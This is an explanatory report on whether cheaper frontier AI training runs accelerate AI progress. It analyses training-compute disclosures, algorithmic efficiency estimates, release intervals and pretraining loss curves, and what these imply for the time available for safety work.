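# Does cheaper, faster AI training speed up progress, and what does that leave for safety work?

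## How frontier models are trained and what cheap and fast mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Their abilities come from training rather than being programmed one at a time. To train a model, a laboratory's computers work through huge quantities of text and tasks, and after each batch they slightly adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up the model's neural network. Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. A large run uses on the order of 1e26 FLOP (10 to the power 26).

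Better methods and data let a laboratory reach the same result with fewer operations. It can then train the same model for less money, train more models, or use the savings to train a stronger one. Whether this speeds up AI progress as a whole is a separate question, and so is its effect on safety work, which here means the testing, monitoring and research that people do on one model before a more capable one replaces it.

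The question became pressing in the second half of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Amodei called for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast more capable models arrive, so that work on the risks could keep up. In November OpenAI published some of its internal measurements, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculated that one indicator of progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP. In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong,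 backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less computation, someone could train it unobserved in more places.

### From first experiment to release

Work on a new model begins with small experiments, in which researchers test ideas, such as a different network design or a cleaner set of training text, on models far smaller than the one the laboratory plans to build. Small models are informative because performance follows fairly regular curves as training budgets grow. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that when the ratio of training text to model size is fixed, a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular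 benchmarks. A team can therefore train a handful of small models, fit the curve and roughly predict how accurate a model with a much larger budget should be. If an idea raises the whole curve, the team tries it at larger scale.

Research of this kind takes up most of the budget. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the computation behind AI, found that the final runs of released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, which came to 5 billion dollars in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. A cheaper final run by itself touches only a small part of the bill. (These are shares of money. The shares of FLOP may differ, because chips often run at different efficiency in research and in training.)

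Once the team has settled on a design, pretraining starts. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the loop. The model begins with random weights. At every position in a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The computer compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, works out a penalty, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the true text more probable. Then it moves on to more text. The average penalty is the pretraining loss:

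$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the true token at position t, given everything before it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a blind choice among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. He considers progress in compressors the key to understanding how AI advances.

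Pretraining produces a base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't reflect later changes to the model, which can be large. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

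That later stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a science problem. A grader scores each attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model also learns to act as a helpful assistant during RL. RL used to take only a small share of training FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the old ratio of pretraining to post-training, which includes everything after pretraining, at about 100 to 1. Around September 2024, researchers developed new reasoning techniques that made extra post-training far more worthwhile. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a laboratory could now cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance.

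Developers then test the model, use it internally and release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents the company's safeguards in this order. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. At external deployment, the company also guards against misuse by the public. The internal stage deserves more attention than it once did because a laboratory's staff can now use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Part of the speed-up, and part of the risk, therefore comes before release.

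### Three intervals

"Faster" can mean that any of three intervals is shorter. The experiment interval is the time from one experiment to the next, which determines how quickly a team can act on what it has just learned. The generation interval is the time a laboratory takes to get from one model to a clearly more capable one. The release interval is the time between public launches, however small the improvement.

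Outsiders can directly observe only launches, and counting launches can miss new models or count an old one as new. A chart that Anthropic published in December 2026 includes three internal models, dated August, September and November, that a count of launches would miss because the company had not released them. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly released Claude. A company can also keep training an old base model and launch the result under a new version number. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 trained for longer, without a new pretraining run. Whether the three internal models are three generations depends on how much each improves on the one before.

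Delays also differ in which interval they lengthen. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay lengthens the generation interval. Holding back a finished model would lengthen the release interval, but the laboratory could still start on the next one.

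### How long a training run takes

A single division gives the training time:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' advertised peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

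Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips of that speed perform 4e19 FLOP per second in total. At that rate, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 1e25 FLOP takes about 3 days.

A month on this cluster is enough for one run of 1e26 FLOP or ten runs of 1e25. Researchers can do the ten one after another, getting a result every three days and a chance to change course each time. Running all ten at once, on 10,000 chips each, takes the same computation but makes the experiment interval ten times longer. All ten finish on day 29, so researchers can't use the results of one to plan another.

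The formula works better for pretraining than for RL. In RL, the model has to finish an attempt before a grader can score it, and a task that takes hours will take hours no matter how many chips are available. The formula also leaves out crashes, restarts and the days people spend deciding what to run next.

### Cheap in money, in FLOP and in days

Suppose one chip costs 2 dollars an hour, a round figure for illustration. The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours, so it costs about 139 million dollars. Changing one thing at a time shows that the three kinds of cheapness are only loosely related.

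| Change | FLOP | Chips | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1e26 | 100,000 | 29 | $139 million |
| Price per chip-hour halves | 1e26 | 100,000 | 29 | $69 million |
| Twice as many chips | 1e26 | 200,000 | 14 | $139 million |
| A tenth of the FLOP, same chips | 1e25 | 100,000 | 3 | $14 million |
| A tenth of the FLOP, a tenth of the chips | 1e25 | 10,000 | 29 | $14 million |

The row with twice as many chips slightly overstates the benefit of larger clusters, since utilisation tends to fall as more chips work together. A FLOP count also doesn't show the precision of the arithmetic, and chips run faster at lower precision. Nesov puts 8-bit arithmetic at about 2 times the speed of 16-bit on older Nvidia chips, and 4.4 times on the newer Rubin. Two runs of 1e26 FLOP on the same number of chips can differ by those factors in how many days they take.

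Actual training figures for individual models are scarce. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 1e26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The two figures are consistent, since 30 million dollars buys about 2e25 FLOP at the prices in the table.

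A developer's final training runs can get cheaper while its total spending on research and development rises. The price of a final run does not include the experiments needed to learn how to make it cheap. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, but with the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would have reached the same overall performance. Yet OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

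### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training computation produces with the methods and data available at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it improves roughly threefold a year, so a fixed level of performance takes about a third as many FLOP each year as the year before. Effective compute is the FLOP used in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Physical training computation grew about 4.5-fold a year, so effective compute grew more than tenfold a year. An informal estimate by Anthropic adds another factor of 3 for post-training, which brings the total to more than 30-fold. These figures all predate the events of 2026, and the growth in physical computation is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for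 2022 to 2024.

On the example cluster, a threefold gain lets the laboratory repeat last year's 29-day run in under ten days. It could also fit three such runs into the month, or spend the month on one model that would have needed 3e26 FLOP with last year's methods.

Efficiency figures miss some real progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the engineering that keeps utilisation steady as chips get faster and more of them work in parallel. If utilisation is the same as last year, an outside observer sees bigger runs but no algorithmic progress, even though the bigger runs would have been impossible without that engineering.

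### The links between cheap training and safety time

The claim that cheaper training speeds up AI progress and leaves less room for safety work contains five smaller claims. Any one of them could be false on its own, and the relevant evidence differs for each.

1. Training runs get cheaper. The test is the FLOP needed for a fixed level of capability. A small run that yields a weaker model proves nothing.

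2. Laboratories turn the saving into more, shorter or stronger runs. They may prefer to do something else with it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference, which is the running of finished models, and chips that a cheaper run frees can go to paying customers.

3. Researchers learn faster. A three-day run helps only if somebody can make sense of the result and design the next run in comparable time. Computation was not the only thing OpenAI lacked in 2025: by Epoch AI's account, taking post-training further would also have needed data that the company did not have.

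4. Stronger models arrive sooner. The generation interval is the thing to measure here, and an early launch can be a poor guide to it. OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger GPT-5, as Transformer notes, but market pressure favoured a smaller model at once. AI systems that do research complicate the picture, since each stronger model may then shorten the wait for the next. METR (2026) calls the size of this effect a critical question and finds it hard to measure, partly because most benchmarks of AI research ability have no human baseline, or one that stops at 8 or 40 hours of work.

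5. Safety work gets less time. This follows if a laboratory starts on the next generation whether or not it has finished examining the last, and if safety work does not speed up by as much as everything else. The legislation that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines is aimed at the first of those conditions. The second depends on how much of the work AI systems can take over, and how much still has to wait for people.

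## Measuring how much computation a frontier model needs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many took far less computation than that. He wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much computation goes into Claude models. Laboratories normally keep such numbers secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

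backslashN reports that the total covers RL as well as pretraining, citing a follow-up message from McCandlish. A figure for pretraining alone would be less informative, since RL has been the fastest-growing part of training.

But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the wording is compatible with more than 1e26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models below 1e26 FLOP would then be Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and perhaps 5.0. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, fits this reading. Anthropic credits human research for the jump and keeps the details secret, but the analysis names a larger training budget as another likely factor. If Nesov is right, the strongest Claude models of 2026 still took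 a lot of compute to train, and the disclosure mainly concerns the tier below them.

An upper limit is also weak evidence about the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took only about 2e25 FLOP to train, judging by its reported cost. Anthropic could have made its runs nearly five times as large since then without exceeding the limit. Modest runs had also reached the frontier before. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times its training computation, while the very largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

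Jared Kaplan went further in a post the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithmic progress has contributed so much that the FLOP in a training run is now a poor guide to what the model can do. He thinks that if AI keeps making research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 1e26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. Computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, he adds, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. The plausibility of his forecast about single runs depends on how fast efficiency improves.

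### Why outside estimates ran high

An outsider without the developer's figures can estimate a training run's computation from the hardware. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100 chips perform about 1e26 operations in two months. A single run would use that much only if the laboratory gave it the whole cluster for the full two months, and the laboratory also needs those chips to run experiments and serve paying customers.

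The other route goes through the size of the model. For every token of text, training takes about six operations per active parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. (Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time.) With N active parameters and r tokens of text per parameter, the total is

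$$C \approx 6 \times N \times (rN) = 6rN^2$$

Before the disclosure, Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3e26 FLOP. The new guess is 450 billion and 60 tokens, which gives 7e25, about a quarter as much. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the total, and the lower parameter count roughly halves it again because the number of parameters is squared in the calculation.

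Nesov also checks a guess against the profit margin it implies for selling access to the model. A smaller model costs less to run, so the implied margin would now be implausibly high. To lower it, Nesov assumes that Anthropic's chips run at around 40% utilisation rather than 60 to 70%, and that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov fitted the revised estimate to the disclosure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

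A model's total also depends on which computation is counted. A developer may use a large model to write synthetic text for training a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the FLOP used to train the larger. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly by imitating Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If so, a model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP got some of its ability from a run that probably used more. Anyone who wanted to reproduce it from scratch would need enough computation for both runs.

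### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

For years the standard estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the FLOP needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.83 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period.

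In the historical data, budgets grew as methods improved, so a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this bias could shrink the estimated total gain from better methods about tenfold. That would lower the annual gain to a factor of roughly 2.2.

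Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two by looking at models that differ only in size. They first needed a capability scale that covers weak and strong models alike, since any single benchmark soon becomes too easy. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

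where C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used composite score, applies the same approach on a different scale.

The next step relates capability to training FLOP, F:

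$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

In this calculation, k is the capability gained from extra computation, and b (not the benchmark above) is the quality of the methods and data. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families each contain four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so the slope within each family gives k without the effect of better methods. The average slope is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

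Small changes in k change that number a lot because k sits inside an exponential. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold saving in compute per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their size, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

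Errors in the FLOP figures cause proportional errors in the measured efficiency gain. If an outsider believes that a new model took 3e26 FLOP when it really took a quarter of that, the measured gain will be four times too small, because capability that came from better methods gets attributed to extra computation. If outsiders have overestimated the computation in frontier runs in general, as McCandlish says they have for Claude, then methods have improved faster than these studies show.

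The estimates also indicate how large a lead in methods Kaplan's forecast would require. If a developer stops at 1e26 FLOP while a rival trains with 1e27, it can make up the difference with methods about 15 months ahead of the rival's, assuming efficiency improves sixfold a year. At the older rate of 2.83, it needs a lead of more than two years. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than other developers, though he can't see their data. But a developer can stay at the frontier this way only if rivals fail to copy its methods or also stop growing their runs. Anthropic may not be relying on such a lead, since Nesov guesses that the pretraining run it has put off until January will take about 1.5e27 FLOP.

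### Savings that depend on the size of the run

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of FLOP in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They defined the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP. Then they removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model to see how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

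Most of the individual changes, such as those to the optimiser or the normalisation of signals inside the network, cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together, including the move to the modern type of network, saved only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total saving at this scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

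The missing gains seem to come from methods that help more as runs grow. Before 2017 the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token after another. The Transformer, which replaced it, handles all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell along a steeper curve. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C to the power −α for the old method and −α′ for the new one, then

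$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

A new training method reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every size if its scaling curve has the same exponent as the old method's, and by a growing factor as size increases if its curve is steeper. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured model size too heavily. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, developers increase both in equal proportion. The two rules give similar splits for small training runs and increasingly different ones for larger runs.

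Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their benchmark for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold and everything else for about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose effects depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small innovations may explain the difference.

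The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the measured exponents. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform. The study also covers methods only up to 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning.

If the finding holds, a small developer gains much less from published methods than a frontier laboratory does. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have cut the computation needed at 1e16 FLOP by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. The finding also counts against Kaplan's forecast. If methods have looked better every year partly because runs were growing, a developer that stops at 1e26 FLOP loses the part of the improvement that came from growth. It may also miss good ideas whose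 benefits appear only in larger runs.

Measured efficiency growth depends on the comparison. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. For estimating how much computation the next model needs, the useful comparison is with the last one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that companies already make this comparison, measuring their progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so scale-dependence would inflate the companies' figures only slightly.

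### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, split the gains differently. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of training text. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, made up of useful pages that a trained classifier picked from scrapes of the whole web. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 1e19 FLOP.

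They couldn't compare the models by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text it has learned from. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the computation needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were largely independent: adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. (The match with the other 88% is a coincidence.)

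This is consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues give to the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch to Transformers came before Patel and Han's period began. But the two analyses do disagree about data. Gundlach and colleagues credit better datasets with at most a factor of three and leave them out of their total.

| Estimate | Period | Size of runs | FLOP saving per year |
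|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | historical models | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | small, extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | frontier models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | up to 1e19 FLOP | about 1.9-fold |

The last figure, the lowest in the table, comes from multiplying Patel and Han's two factors and spreading the result over six years. The runs behind it were ten million times smaller than 1e26 FLOP, and Patel and Han doubt that the split between data and models holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. A test with small models also doesn't measure the design work that made huge runs possible. Patel and Han didn't examine synthetic data, which the laboratories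 use widely.

Ho and colleagues' rate is higher partly because they used scores from finished models, including reasoning models, while the other estimates cover pretraining. Their rate therefore includes the roughly tenfold saving in pretraining from reasoning techniques, though reasoning models also cost much more to run.

None of these estimates covers 2026. The only figure for that year is Nesov's guess that new pretraining methods, available after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5.0, cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP, repeating it with the new methods would take 1e26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. On those numbers, a developer would still need a run above McCandlish's line to match Anthropic's best public model.

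### The final run and the whole bill

The best-known cheap training run produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek had stated that this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model.

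The figure is believable for the final run, because the published details are consistent. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives 3.3e24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3.4e14 operations a second. That is around a third of its 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary rate. Post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, worth about 10,000 dollars. But V3 also learned to reason from the output of R1, another DeepSeek model, and the 5,000 hours don't include training R1.

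DeepSeek has not said what the research cost. If its final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its computing spending, the range for the developers in the previous section, the total would have been between 25 and 58 million dollars. Developers rarely publish this total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their computation, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

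OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even as its research spending grew. Each earlier GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, as Transformer notes. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining and cost far less. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but a larger model needs more time and computation for each of the enormous number of tasks it works through in reinforcement learning. The experiments to make the techniques work at that size would have added further delay, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

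On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training FLOP to reach GPT-5's score by scaling up alone. Part of the improvement came from the large amount of extra computation that GPT-5 does for every answer at that setting.

Such savings can run out quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are scaling up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the 2 million dollars of post-training in its GPT-4.5 example would grow to 200 million in eight months, wiping out the savings on pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the dip would be brief and that GPT-6 would probably take more training computation than GPT-4.5.

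## Measuring whether releases and capabilities have sped up

A count of launches is a poor guide to progress. It is more useful to look at how many days passed between releases and how much each new model gained on a capability index. The table shows both for OpenAI and Anthropic, along with release dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI. It omits small variants, minor updates, OpenAI's "pro" versions (o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro) and any model that scored below another model in the table that the same company had released by then. The gains come from unrounded scores.

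| Model | Released | Days since row above | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | 128.3 | – |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | 135.2 | 6.9 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.3 | 7.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 120 | 146.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 150.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 152.0 | 1.8 |
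| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | – | 126.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 112 | 130.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 Oct 2024 | 124 | 134.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 125 | 141.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 143.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | 146.4 | 2.6 |
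| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | 149.9 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's first three intervals between releases average 120 days and its last four average 68, so releases became about three quarters more frequent. But the average gain per release fell from 5.0 points to 2.1, and the index's rate of increase slowed from 15 points a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 11 points a year after it. GPT-4.5 is missing from the table because its score of 137.2, in February 2025, was five points below that of o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

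The individual gains are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4.5, 146.6 to 152.6, spans 6 points, more than all but three of the gains in the table. A trend fitted through many releases is more reliable, but the number of launches can still distort it. If every launch is one point in the fit, a company that ships many small updates gets more weight, and its progress can look faster for that reason alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this by preparing the data in four ways. One version keeps only models that set a record, another keeps only the main numbered releases, and two convert the record score into a daily series, so that a month with five launches counts the same as a month with one. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

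### The acceleration of 2024

Those conclusions concern a speed-up that began well before the events of 2026. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, when the best ECI score began growing 90% faster. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts, began growing 40% faster that October. In a separate fit, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

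Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis tested whether a straight line could explain the data just as well. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, ranging from a single line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and scored each on how well it predicted the later part. On three of four measures (ECI, time horizon and a mathematics index), two separate lines did best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and climbing two to three times as fast. The hyperbola and other upward curves also did well on some measures, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain.

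The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. The 2024 acceleration is well supported for such tasks and much less so for work that is hard to grade.

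### Loss curves in 2026

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mostly from pretraining loss. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not seen in training. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed, with GPT-4o and o1 both at about 0.904 and o3 at 0.902, as 机器之心 reports, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876. Loss is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

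Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR gets ratios from four to ten when it draws the lines differently, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

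The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is so small. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4 came out a year after GPT-3.5, and loss fell by about 0.08 between them, half the pace of 2026. The long flat stretch came between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, so "seven times faster" compares an unusually fast period with an unusually slow one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining could still improve. Mowshowitz, however, notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token now covers more text, the model has more to predict at each step, so the loss per token rises. Without a correction, this could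 have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter, but it could not by itself have produced a steep fall two years later.

Ord's other complaint is that OpenAI tests on code, and recent models have trained on more of it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds little sign of this problem in open-weight models. Ivanov measured their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses rose and fell together. OpenAI may have shifted its training data towards code more than the developers of these models did, but the result makes it less likely that code alone explains the effect.

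Small differences on this scale matter to OpenAI. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A developer at 0.732 whose loss falls by 0.156 a year would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

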